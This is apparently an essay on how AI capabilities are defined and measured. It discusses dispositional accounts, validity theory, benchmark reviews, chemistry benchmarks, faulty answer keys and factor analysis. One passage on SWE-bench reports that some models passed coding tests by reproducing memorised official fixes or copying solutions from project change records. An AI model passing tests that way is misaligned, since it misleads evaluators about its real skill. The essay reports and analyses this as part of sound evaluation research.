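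Another worry is that "some set of test conditions" could include a prompt that contains the answer, so that any model that can copy would succeed. Harding and Sharadin reply that copying explains such an output better than solving the problem does, so it isn't an attempt. With this safeguard, they recommend testing each model under the conditions that suit it best, instead of giving every model the same prompt. If the rival with 80 correct chemistry answers would have got 88 with a different prompt, a comparison using one shared prompt ranks the two models' performance, not their capability. Buyers who know their staff will all use the same prompt may still prefer the shared one, but they are then comparing how the models would do in their own office.

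### A shortcut that always works

Harding and Sharadin concede in a footnote that Kevin's success is a coincidence only if his method and real forgery detection would give different results in some possible case. If his shortcut would give the right verdict on every vase, it seems fair to say that he can use it to detect forgeries.

A student might balance chemical equations by trial and error, while a program counts atoms and eliminates unknowns. If both methods work on every reaction with a single independent solution, both the student and the program can balance such reactions. By the same reasoning, both can do the equivalent algebra, which is to find the smallest positive whole numbers that satisfy the conservation equations for a printed reaction. Editing the prompt doesn't help to separate balancing from the algebra, because any edit changes both tasks or neither.

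Harding and Sharadin accept that their practical test can't distinguish capabilities that lead to the same behaviour under all conditions. They think many philosophically interesting capabilities may be like this, such as really understanding a text and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. Their definition might still distinguish such capabilities, because it refers to the best explanation of an output. "It counted atoms" might explain an answer better than "it solved linear equations", even if the two always predicted the same answers, and researchers could look inside the model to find out.

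That possibility doesn't fit well with the footnote. If a shortcut that works in every possible case is enough for an ability, then facts about the method describe how a model balances reactions but don't determine whether it can. The footnote's concession therefore supports the view that two exact descriptions of the same possible tasks are true of the same models, even if they suggest different things to a reader.

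The word "possible" is important here. If an auctioneer handled only vases that Kevin had already seen, he could employ Kevin to detect forgeries, and Harding and Sharadin would say that Kevin can detect them in that environment but not in general. Likewise, a tutoring website with a fixed stock of 500 chemistry exercises could rely on a model that had memorised all 500 answers. A report could truthfully say that the model can solve the site's exercises, but not that it can solve chemistry exercises in general, even if nobody on the site ever met an exercise that showed the difference.

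### Success measured against difficulty

Most abilities come in degrees, and a yes-or-no definition handles these less well. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat capabilities as a matter of degree. They argue that capabilities are dispositions, properties that concern what would happen under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and some glasses are more fragile than others. An engineer measures fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks, which is far more informative than hitting it with an assortment of objects and reporting the percentage that broke it.

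Voudouris and colleagues propose to measure capabilities in the same way, as a relationship between difficulty and success. They write it as

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given features of the context π and properties of the system θ. For a capability, the relevant features are the demands of the task. Other features affect a system's inclination to do something instead of its chance of succeeding, such as whether the user seems malicious, and Voudouris and colleagues use these to define propensities. An evaluator measures a capability by keeping the system fixed, varying the demands, and recording how often it succeeds.

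Their own example is arithmetic, where the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The 30 chemistry calculations can be grouped by number of steps. In the table, model A is the invented model and model B is a rival with the same total.

| Steps in the calculation | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
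| 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 30 | 24 | 24 |

Both models score 80%, but A gets much worse as the steps increase, while B hardly does. If s is the number of steps, a simple curve that roughly fits A's results is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(7.7 − 2.7s)),

which gives 99%, 91% and 40% for one, two and three steps. The variable s does the work of π, and the two constants summarise the model's contribution, θ. For four steps the curve gives about 4%. The same kind of curve fitted to B gives about 70%. Anyone with a lot of four-step calculations to do would want to know this, and could not learn it from the 80%. The forecasts do assume that the curves continue in the same way beyond the tested range, and they depend heavily on only eight three-step items.

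Voudouris and colleagues show how odd it is to treat an average as a measurement by imagining people who want to measure the temperature of a cup of tea but have no theory of heat. They dip in eight indicators, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, and count how many react. Five do, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The number would tend to be higher for hotter tea, but also for a collection with more chocolate. Likewise, in the chemistry test, a mix of 4 one-step, 6 two-step and 20 three-step calculations would lower A's expected score from 80% to about 56%, and B's only to 77%, although neither model had changed.

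Voudouris and colleagues describe four stages of measurement. Evaluators state exactly which system they are testing, propose which demands affect its success, rate the items for these demands, and then vary the demands and map the results. The ratings must not depend on how the tested systems performed. If "difficult" just means "often answered wrongly", saying that a model failed because the items were difficult explains nothing. Voudouris and colleagues make the same complaint about statistical methods that estimate difficulty and ability together from the scores alone.

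They admit that nobody yet has a good theory of which features make problems hard for AI models. NIST found that the difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond barely predicted models' results, which suggests how large the gap is. They answer that the inventors of early thermometers made progress despite mistaken theories of heat, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. This is a good reason to begin the research, but it is less help to someone who has to publish a report next month. Early thermometer makers could check their instruments against fixed points such as boiling water, while chemistry questions have no agreed equivalent.

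If such a theory existed, it would be especially useful for tasks too dangerous to test. An evaluator could measure a model on harmless syntheses with the same demands as a prohibited one and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate the strength of a beam without breaking it. Voudouris and colleagues say the main scientific challenge is finding a scale of demands that covers both the harmless and the dangerous tasks.

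### The chemistry test under both accounts

Both accounts define a capability by what would happen in cases beyond those tested, and both distinguish attempting a task from succeeding at it. But they lead to different next steps. On the spectrum problems, an evaluator who followed Harding and Sharadin would look for better conditions, such as presenting the spectra in another format. If the model then solved the problems reliably, on their account it would have had the ability all along. An evaluator who followed Voudouris and colleagues would vary the demands of the problems, and might find that the model nearly always identifies molecules with up to eight carbon atoms and almost never identifies larger ones.

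Each method can also reveal problems that the other misses. Memorised answers would produce the same steady success on calculations of every length that looked like an advantage for Model B, since recalling an answer is no harder when the calculation is longer. Before recommending B for four-step work, an evaluator should change the numbers in the items and check whether B's answers change with them. Conversely, a model could answer every edited version of a one-step problem correctly and still fail at three steps.

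The wording of a description is also more useful on the dispositional account, because it can suggest what makes an item difficult. Someone who thinks of an item as balancing a reaction may expect ions or unfamiliar formulas to make it harder. Someone who thinks of it as solving linear equations may expect the number of unknowns or the size of the solution to matter. Burning octane instead of methane still involves four unknowns, but the solution goes from (1, 2, 1, 2) to (2, 25, 16, 18). If the model often failed on reactions like this, and did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar formulas, the algebraic description would be the better guide to its errors. An evaluator can test these hypotheses about difficulty even though the two exact descriptions cover the same tasks.

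### Evidence for a claim about chemistry

Testing theorists use "validity" to mean how well evidence supports what people infer from a score. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen and colleagues first separate claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. People can measure a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, directly, but they can measure a construct, such as reasoning, only through signs of it. Salaudeen and colleagues then distinguish five types of validity.

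Content validity requires the items to cover the relevant cases. A report on the invented model would need to include a map of chemistry showing which parts the 100 items cover. The map would have large gaps, since no item involves planning a synthesis. The report would also need to include a check for items that test something else, such as the ability to read badly formatted data. The usual evidence is expert judgement. In 1975 Charles Lawshe devised a simple measure of it, the content validity ratio, which is (n − N/2) / (N/2), where N is the number of experts and n is the number who call an item essential. If nine out of ten chemists call an item essential, its ratio is 0.8. If only three do, the ratio is −0.4, and the item probably doesn't belong in the test.

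Even a test with perfect coverage could give results that hold only in the test setting. External validity is the extent to which results carry over to other settings. For the chemistry claim, evaluators could compare results on multiple-choice and open questions, with several prompts, and on items from different sources. The researchers' own conflicting statements about GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes, show how easily people overestimate evidence of external validity. Salaudeen and colleagues say that GPQA's generalisability remains unverified without comparison to other multiple-choice science tests. In the brief for Stanford HAI, four of the same researchers write that it does generalise to other graduate-level assessments. The more cautious statement is preferable because the brief reports no results from any such assessment.

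Criterion validity concerns whether scores agree with an accepted standard, measured either at the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). A laboratory could give several models the chemistry test and then record how many unknown samples each identifies correctly over the following months. If the higher-scoring models also identified more samples, the laboratory could use the test to choose between models, even if nobody could say exactly what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues accept this practical kind of support, following the testing theorists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. The models' scores would need to differ enough to reveal a relationship, and the laboratory would learn very little if they all fell between 82 and 85. GPQA has some evidence of concurrent validity because its makers tested human experts, who answered 65% of the questions correctly according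 to the Stanford HAI brief. Salaudeen and colleagues find no evidence that GPQA scores predict later performance.

A claim about a construct also needs construct validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues divide into three parts. The test's internal structure should match the construct (structural validity), so in a chemistry test, recall, calculation and interpreting spectra might need to form a recognisable group. Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and differ from scores on tests of constructs that are supposed to be distinct (discriminant validity). If models' chemistry scores matched their history scores as closely as their scores on other chemistry tests, the items might be measuring general knowledge or skill at taking tests.

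Consequential validity is about what happens when people use a test's results. Relevant evidence would include studies of laboratories that chose a model because of its chemistry score, and checks on whether developers had started training models on recall questions at the expense of other skills. Some theorists don't count consequences as part of validity. Denny Borsboom, for example, considers a test valid if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues include consequences because people make important decisions based on AI tests. Borsboom has a point about whether a claim of skill is true, since a laboratory's mistakes don't make a model worse at chemistry. But the consequences do affect how much evidence an author should have before publishing. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stronger evidence and independent replication where an error could do serious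 harm, and less where the stakes are low, as in a puzzle game.

A report rarely needs all five kinds of evidence in equal amounts. For the claim that the model correctly answers about 84% of multiple-choice questions on certain chemistry topics, content and external validity matter most, because the evaluators have directly measured what they are claiming. To predict a result on a professional exam from the same score, they would also need criterion validity. The claim that the model is "skilled at chemistry" also needs construct validity, and is the hardest of the three to support. Similarly, the Stanford HAI brief finds that GPQA mostly supports claims about graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, that claims about specialised science in general need more evidence, and that claims about general graduate-level reasoning are largely unsupported.

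Salaudeen and colleagues hold that construct validity follows automatically when someone measures exactly what the claim is about. This is right for a claim about accuracy, but it needs care with a narrow skill claim, which is still partly a claim about why the model succeeds. "The model is skilled at balancing equations" seems to be about something evaluators can measure directly, but by Harding and Sharadin's standard the claim would be false if the model had memorised every item, even though its score would be no lower.

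### Causes, uses and networks

Theorists still disagree about what construct validity is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, compares three accounts and defends the oldest, Cronbach and Meehl's, which is based on a network of relations between properties.

Borsboom's account is the most demanding. It requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. For the invented test, each model would have to contain something that is its skill at chemistry, and more of it would have to produce more correct answers. Freiesleben thinks this might be defensible for people, whose abilities plausibly correspond to mechanisms in the brain, but is hard to defend for language models.

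Supporters of Borsboom could appeal to interpretability research, which tries to identify the parts of a model that produce particular behaviour. If researchers found the parts responsible for a capability in chemistry, the capability's existence would no longer be in doubt. Freiesleben answers that most findings so far are much narrower, such as mechanisms for adding numbers or for representing the Golden Gate Bridge. The supporters could also accept that models have no such properties and stop talking about their capabilities. He considers this too restrictive, because people use talk of capabilities to describe and predict what models do, whatever exists inside them. A third option is to treat a capability as the behaviour itself, but then one capability could not cause another. For example, doing well on spectra doesn't cause a model to do well on calculations. Freiesleben says this option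 would leave only a pattern of associations, much like Cronbach and Meehl's network.

Voudouris and colleagues ask for less than Borsboom does, but for more than a correlation between two scores. They too require a capability to have a causal basis, but their evidence is how success changes when an evaluator alters the task, and they don't need to know what inside the model is responsible. If model A fails more often when a third step is added, and the items are otherwise alike, then the extra step causes failures.

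In the account that Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, the evaluator states the assumptions that lead from a score to an interpretation or a decision, and gives evidence for each. An evaluator can defend the steps from 84 correct answers to "this model is suitable for our laboratory" without settling whether skill at chemistry exists. Freiesleben objects that the account explains a lot about how people use scores but little about what the scores measure. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical properties usually need a network to support them. Some theorists therefore regard the three accounts as complementary, and Freiesleben agrees that the network account should borrow from Messick and Kane once the legal and ethical uses of scores become more important.

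Freiesleben sets out four stages for the network account. Before writing any test items, researchers specify which tasks make up a capability and how it should relate to other capabilities. They then build and validate a benchmark for each task. Next, they combine the task scores into a weighted score for the capability and check whether it correlates with other capabilities as expected. Finally, they resolve any conflicts. A network for chemistry might include recall, calculation and spectra, with a strong expected relationship to physics and almost none to emotional intelligence.

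For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model that arranges human abilities in three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities (such as reasoning and working memory) in the middle, and a general factor at the top. As he acknowledges, language models are not people, and their abilities may be related quite differently. He starts there because readers will understand words like "reasoning" as they do when the words describe people, so the technical meaning should stay close to the ordinary one. This keeps the vocabulary intelligible, but it is also risky because readers will expect the human pattern of abilities whether or not the models have it. Only the later checks can show that the models lack it.

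Those checks may well fail. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which in people usually go together. Either the benchmarks are faulty or the network is wrong for models, and researchers can't tell which from the correlations alone. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. That seems sensible for now, since a review of 445 benchmarks found that nearly half aimed to measure properties whose definitions were contested or missing. But if researchers always blamed the benchmarks, no evidence could count against the network. They could guard against this by deciding in advance how many well-validated benchmarks must contradict a prediction before they revise it.

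Borsboom has two further criticisms of networks. He doubts that relations of this kind can pick out exactly one property, and he says that correlations are not enough, however large. Freiesleben replies to the first that networks in psychology are sparse partly because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas a language model can take as many as researchers write. He replies to the second that if real causes exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so a network that doesn't fit the data is wrong in any case. He adds that if there are no such causes, a good fit still gives some justification for using the human vocabulary. The second reply is weaker, because a network that fits is compatible with several different causes, and these may lead to different results when a user sets a new kind of task.

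On the network account, the choice of category label can change what a claim of skill predicts. Freiesleben accepts that researchers who place reasoning in different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. Suppose one group labels the 30 calculations "chemistry" and expects scores to rise and fall with knowledge of reactions, while another labels them "quantitative reasoning" and expects scores to rise and fall with results in physics and finance. If only the second pattern appears, the 24 correct answers support a claim about quantitative reasoning better than one about chemistry, even though both groups used the same items. The meaning of an exact description of the balancing task includes no such expectations, so replacing it with another exact description need not change what the claim predicts.

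## What benchmark categories contain

Before a report can give a score for "chemistry", someone has to decide which questions count as chemistry, where to get them and how many of each kind to include. Some researchers audit these decisions by reading the papers that introduce benchmarks and recording how each benchmark was built. Others check the topics or answer keys of the items themselves.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

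In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed articles that present benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded those that did not mainly present a new benchmark, which left 522. In a trial on 50 articles, it wrongly discarded one of the nine that a human reader would have kept. 29 specialists then read the remaining articles, accepted 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

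According to these reviewers, 78% of the articles defined the property their benchmark was meant to measure. The others named a property, such as reasoning, without defining it. About half of the definitions were contested, meaning that other researchers use the same word differently. More than half of the benchmarks were designed to cover only part of their own definition. This is often reasonable, since nobody can test all of chemistry, but the benchmark's name is usually as broad as the definition.

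Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles large numbers. Chemistry textbooks have a similar bias, with many reactions like the burning of methane, which has coefficients of 1 and 2, and far fewer like the burning of octane, which has coefficients up to 25.

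Only 16% of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the rest would have to work out whether a gap such as 84 versus 80 is larger than chance would produce.

The reviewers judged that about 96% of the articles made claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions. If they are right, most of the overstatement comes either from test items that don't match the definition well or from people who later quote the score with only the benchmark's name. About 80% of the articles also gave separate scores for parts of the test, so people who quote only the total often leave out a breakdown the article provided.

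These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and they agreed only 54% of the time on whether an article defined its property. That is little better than chance, as was their agreement on the sampling method. They agreed 93% of the time on whether the claims matched the definition. The review covers only conference papers, so it may miss tests that companies release themselves or that chemists publish in their own journals.

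Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the property they want to measure and say what they have left out, keep unrelated difficulties such as strict answer formats from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole range of tasks. They should also explain what they took from older tests, check whether models have already seen the items, report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the items measure the property. Bean and colleagues demonstrate the list on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They find it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but want more clarity from anyone who interprets the results as evidence of logical reasoning.

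### What counts as chemistry

The word "chemistry" covers quite different items in different tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was for years the standard measure of a model's general knowledge, includes high-school chemistry and college chemistry among its 57 subjects. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that MMLU's 15,908 questions range from recall to problem solving, and that nobody has measured how difficult each one is. A high score therefore doesn't show which kind of question the model gets wrong. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

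Specialists wrote the multiple-choice questions in GPQA. The human experts' score of 65% covers the whole test, so someone making a claim about chemistry would need to know how chemists scored on the chemistry questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, with 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions in dozens of subjects. Academics and other specialists wrote the questions, some of which include an image. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. This selection partly explains the early models' low scores on the finished test.

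Selection of this kind can also change what a category contains. Suppose the makers of the invented chemistry test removed every item that the model in the example answered correctly. That would leave 3 recall items, 6 calculations and 7 spectrum problems. Recall would fall from 60% of the category to 19%, and spectra would rise from 10% to 44%. The model would score zero on the remaining items, though the test would still be labelled "chemistry". Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their own test would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. That description excludes most of a research chemist's work.

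ChemBench (Mirza and colleagues, 2025) covers only chemistry. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes it as 2,788 question–answer pairs that test knowledge, reasoning, calculation and intuition. Leading models did well overall but were weaker on some basic tasks, specialised knowledge, judging what chemists would prefer, and calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

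Even a large benchmark can include very few questions on a particular skill. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, in which ethanol is CCO, and also give it a systematic name. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* counts only 10 questions on converting between the two, all multiple choice, among the 2,634 in the version of ChemBench it examined. A model could get all 10 wrong and lose less than half a percentage point on its overall score. It could also get some right without being able to name a molecule. If two of the four suggested names have the wrong number of carbon atoms, a model that only counts carbons can guess between the other two and be right half the time.

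The same work reports similar ChemBench scores for two OpenAI models from 2024: 61% for GPT-4o and 64% for o1, which works through a problem before answering. One would expect a larger gap if most questions needed several steps of reasoning. A later comparison on a smaller version of the test found no difference among o1 and two settings of o3-mini, a newer reasoning model. These results are a reason to be cautious about citing a ChemBench total as evidence of chemical reasoning. They don't prove that ChemBench mostly measures knowledge, since o1 may not have reasoned well about chemistry.

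*ChemLLM* (2024), a paper introducing a language model for chemistry, describes a second benchmark called ChemBench, which has 4,100 multiple-choice questions on nine tasks about molecules and reactions. The statement that a model "scored 64% on ChemBench" is therefore ambiguous.

Models look weaker at chemistry on newer tests. *ChemInsight* (2026) criticises GPQA and ChemBench for typically reporting a single number, which hides where models fail. Its own scores, which include those of eight of the latest reasoning models, are consistently low. It also describes language models as considerably weaker in chemistry than in history or programming, and as still behind human experts. *ChemPro* (2026), which covers 45 models, argues that researchers have tested too little of the foundational material, such as basic concepts and multi-step numerical problems. An author could cite ChemBench to claim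 that leading models are strong at chemistry, or *ChemInsight* to claim that they are weak. Both results could be right, because the two tests used different questions and different models.

None of these tests covers laboratory work, because they only take written answers. Synthesis planning would suit the format better, but there are often many possible routes, which makes answers hard to score against a key. According to the review of synthetic chemistry, ChemBench is no substitute for testing directly whether a model can predict products and yields, identify starting materials or propose a route. The review also mentions RxnBench, which is closer to how chemists read research. It has 1,525 questions about 305 reaction diagrams and further tasks based on 108 complete papers. A high score on RxnBench would show some skill at reading about reactions, but not that the model could carry one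 out.

### The same answers with different weights

A laboratory that wants to use the invented model to identify unknown samples might decide that spectra should count for half of the score, calculation for 30% and recall for 20%. With the same success rates, the model's score is then

0.2 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 19 + 24 + 15 = 58%.

This figure describes the laboratory's work better than 84% does, at least as far as these three kinds of item can represent it.

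But it is much less certain, because half of it depends on ten spectrum problems. The 95% interval of about 11% to 60% for these problems comes from Wilson's formula. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384. The next table shows how each end of that interval would affect the total, with the recall and calculation rates held at 95% and 80%.

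| Weights for recall, calculation and spectra | Score as observed | If the true spectrum rate is 11% | If the true spectrum rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| Equal | 68% | 62% | 78% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 58% | 48% | 73% |

The model's true skill at spectra hardly affects the total under the original weights, but under the laboratory's weights the total could be anywhere from 48% to 73%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the other two kinds of item. Testing the model on more spectrum problems would narrow this range. If it solved 24 out of 80, its success rate would still be 30%, but the interval for that rate would shrink to about 21–41%, and the range for the total to about 54–63%.

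To do this calculation, the laboratory needs the score and the number of items for each part of the test, not just the 84%. New weights also can't make up for tasks that the test leaves out. For example, no item on the test involves planning syntheses. If that planning made up a quarter of the laboratory's work and the 58% described the rest, the overall figure could be anything from about 44% to 69%.

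### Wrong answer keys

All these figures depend on the answer keys being correct. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The reviewers who approved the questions had spent only a few minutes on each, and the organisers had not required them to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%, which is still large for a test on which models scored low.

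Rejecting any question that models could answer probably contributed to the problem. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the models used for screening correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The organisers reject those, which leaves 190 sound questions. All 50 faulty questions stay, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. Screening has therefore raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

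In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole exam. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were sound. Many of the revisions were to the worked solutions, which graders don't use, so they had no effect on scores. About two-thirds of the chemistry questions that did not pass the first check nevertheless had a valid answer. The most common faults in the wording of chemistry questions were notation errors, which are serious because a lost superscript can turn an ion into a neutral atom.

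One of the paper's chemistry questions originally gave inconsistent masses, so it had no solution, and a model's failure to answer it was not evidence of weakness in chemistry. In the corrected version, three protein molecules and three lipid molecules together have a mass of 101,553 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), so one protein and one lipid have a mass of 33,851 daltons. If the lipid is cardiolipin, at about 1,501 daltons, that leaves 32,350 daltons for the protein.

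After the repairs, all seven models in the main comparison, which have since had successors, scored between 8 and 12 percentage points higher on the full set. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% on the full set, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. The ranking of the models stayed the same, apart from a tie that the new scores broke. The corrections therefore didn't overturn claims about which of these models scored higher, but they did change how far the models fell short of experts.

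The corrected scores warrant some caution. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops one of the seven models. They also used answers from leading models to help find faulty questions, and this step was less likely to reveal an error in the answer key if a model had made the same error. However, human experts made the final decisions.

### Faulty tests in coding and mathematics

Coding benchmarks can have this problem too, though they seem less prone to it because a computer can run the model's program and check whether it works. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a real fault in open-source software, and it succeeds if its changes pass automated tests that it can't see. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems in 2024 and published the 500 they approved as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it abandoned this version too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures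 frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for all 500 is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, but it is at least 82 out of 500, or about 16%.

Some of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a program that fixed the bug with a function of any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. A chemistry answer key would have the first flaw if it accepted "sodium chloride" but rejected "NaCl". It would have the second if a question asked only for the mass of oxygen but the key also required the mass of carbon dioxide.

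These faults make models look worse at coding than they are, but OpenAI also found evidence that scores can overstate their skill. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. A report could still state a model's score accurately, but a newer model's higher score would no longer be good evidence that it was more skilled at software engineering.

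OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public problems, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 to be broken and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The best pass rate had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate is about 587 problems, but only 482 were sound by the engineers' count, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken problems had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, although the engineers named this as the main fault in only about 69. Copying may explain some of the other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped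 the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Epoch AI greatly underestimated the errors in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that it runs with funding from OpenAI. Many of the problems take a specialist hours or days. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI gave a known error rate of 2%, assumed 10% to be safe, and used that figure to estimate that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, is described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. The earlier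 estimate was therefore based on an error rate less than a quarter of the real one.

Faults like these can make even the most cautious sentence about the invented chemistry test false. "The model answered 84 of these 100 items correctly" is true only if the key is right, and without an audit the author knows only that 84 answers matched the key. Suppose a chemist checks the ten spectrum problems and finds that the model was right on three that the grader had marked wrong. The total rises only from 84% to 87%, but the success rate on spectra doubles from 30% to 60%, and the score with the laboratory's weights rises from 58% to 73%.

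## What patterns of scores show about separate skills

Even with a perfect answer key, a chemistry score may reflect general knowledge or skill at taking tests instead of a separate skill. Researchers study this by giving the same tests to many models and checking which scores rise and fall together.

### How to look for abilities in a table of scores

The usual starting point is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test results. It assumes that a few hidden properties, called factors, account for the correlations among a larger number of scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the simplest version as

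x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its factor values, and e is error that affects each test separately, such as a confusing answer format. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher chooses only the number of factors and estimates all the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests depend on which factors, then checks whether the scores fit that pattern.

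Suppose that many models take two chemistry tests and two history tests. The two tests in each subject have a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while a chemistry test and a history test have a correlation of 0.55. At least two sets of loadings fit these results:

| Test | Set 1: general ability | Set 1: chemistry versus history | Set 2: mostly chemistry | Set 2: mostly history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
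| Each chemistry test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Each history test | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

If the factors are uncorrelated and all the scores have the same spread, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. In set 1, this gives 0.80² + 0.30² = 0.73 for two chemistry tests and 0.80² − 0.30² = 0.55 for a chemistry test and a history test. Set 2 gives the same correlations, apart from rounding. But in set 1 a general ability accounts for about 88% of what the tests have in common, while set 2 has no general ability, and two separate abilities account for half each. Statisticians call the change from one set to the other a rotation, and no one can tell from the scores which set is right. In both sets, though, the chemistry tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the history tests, which is better evidence of a separate skill than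 the size of any one factor.

Item response theory deals with single questions instead of whole tests. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. Suppose a spectrum problem has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 1 then has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18%, and a model with an ability of 3 has about 82%. If the problem came with four possible answers, the weaker model could also guess. A common extension of the formula raises its chance to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 39%.

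Researchers usually estimate all these numbers together from a table of right and wrong answers. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. An ability of 1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other models and questions in the analysis. For the same reason, Voudouris and colleagues object that difficulties estimated from scores can't explain those scores.

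The formula assumes that a single ability, θ, is enough to describe each model. If some models were better at recall and others at spectra, one θ per model would fit their answers badly, and the researcher would need a version with several abilities.

### One factor or several

Kearns describes three earlier attempts to find the abilities behind language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis in 2023. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory factor analysis, and Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a related method with no error term. Kearns then repeated the exploratory analysis on a much larger sample.

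| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | 33% of the shared variation, with two other factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Tests from a public leaderboard | About 66% of the variation, with one other factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% of the variation, with two other components |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 72% of the shared variation, with four other factors |

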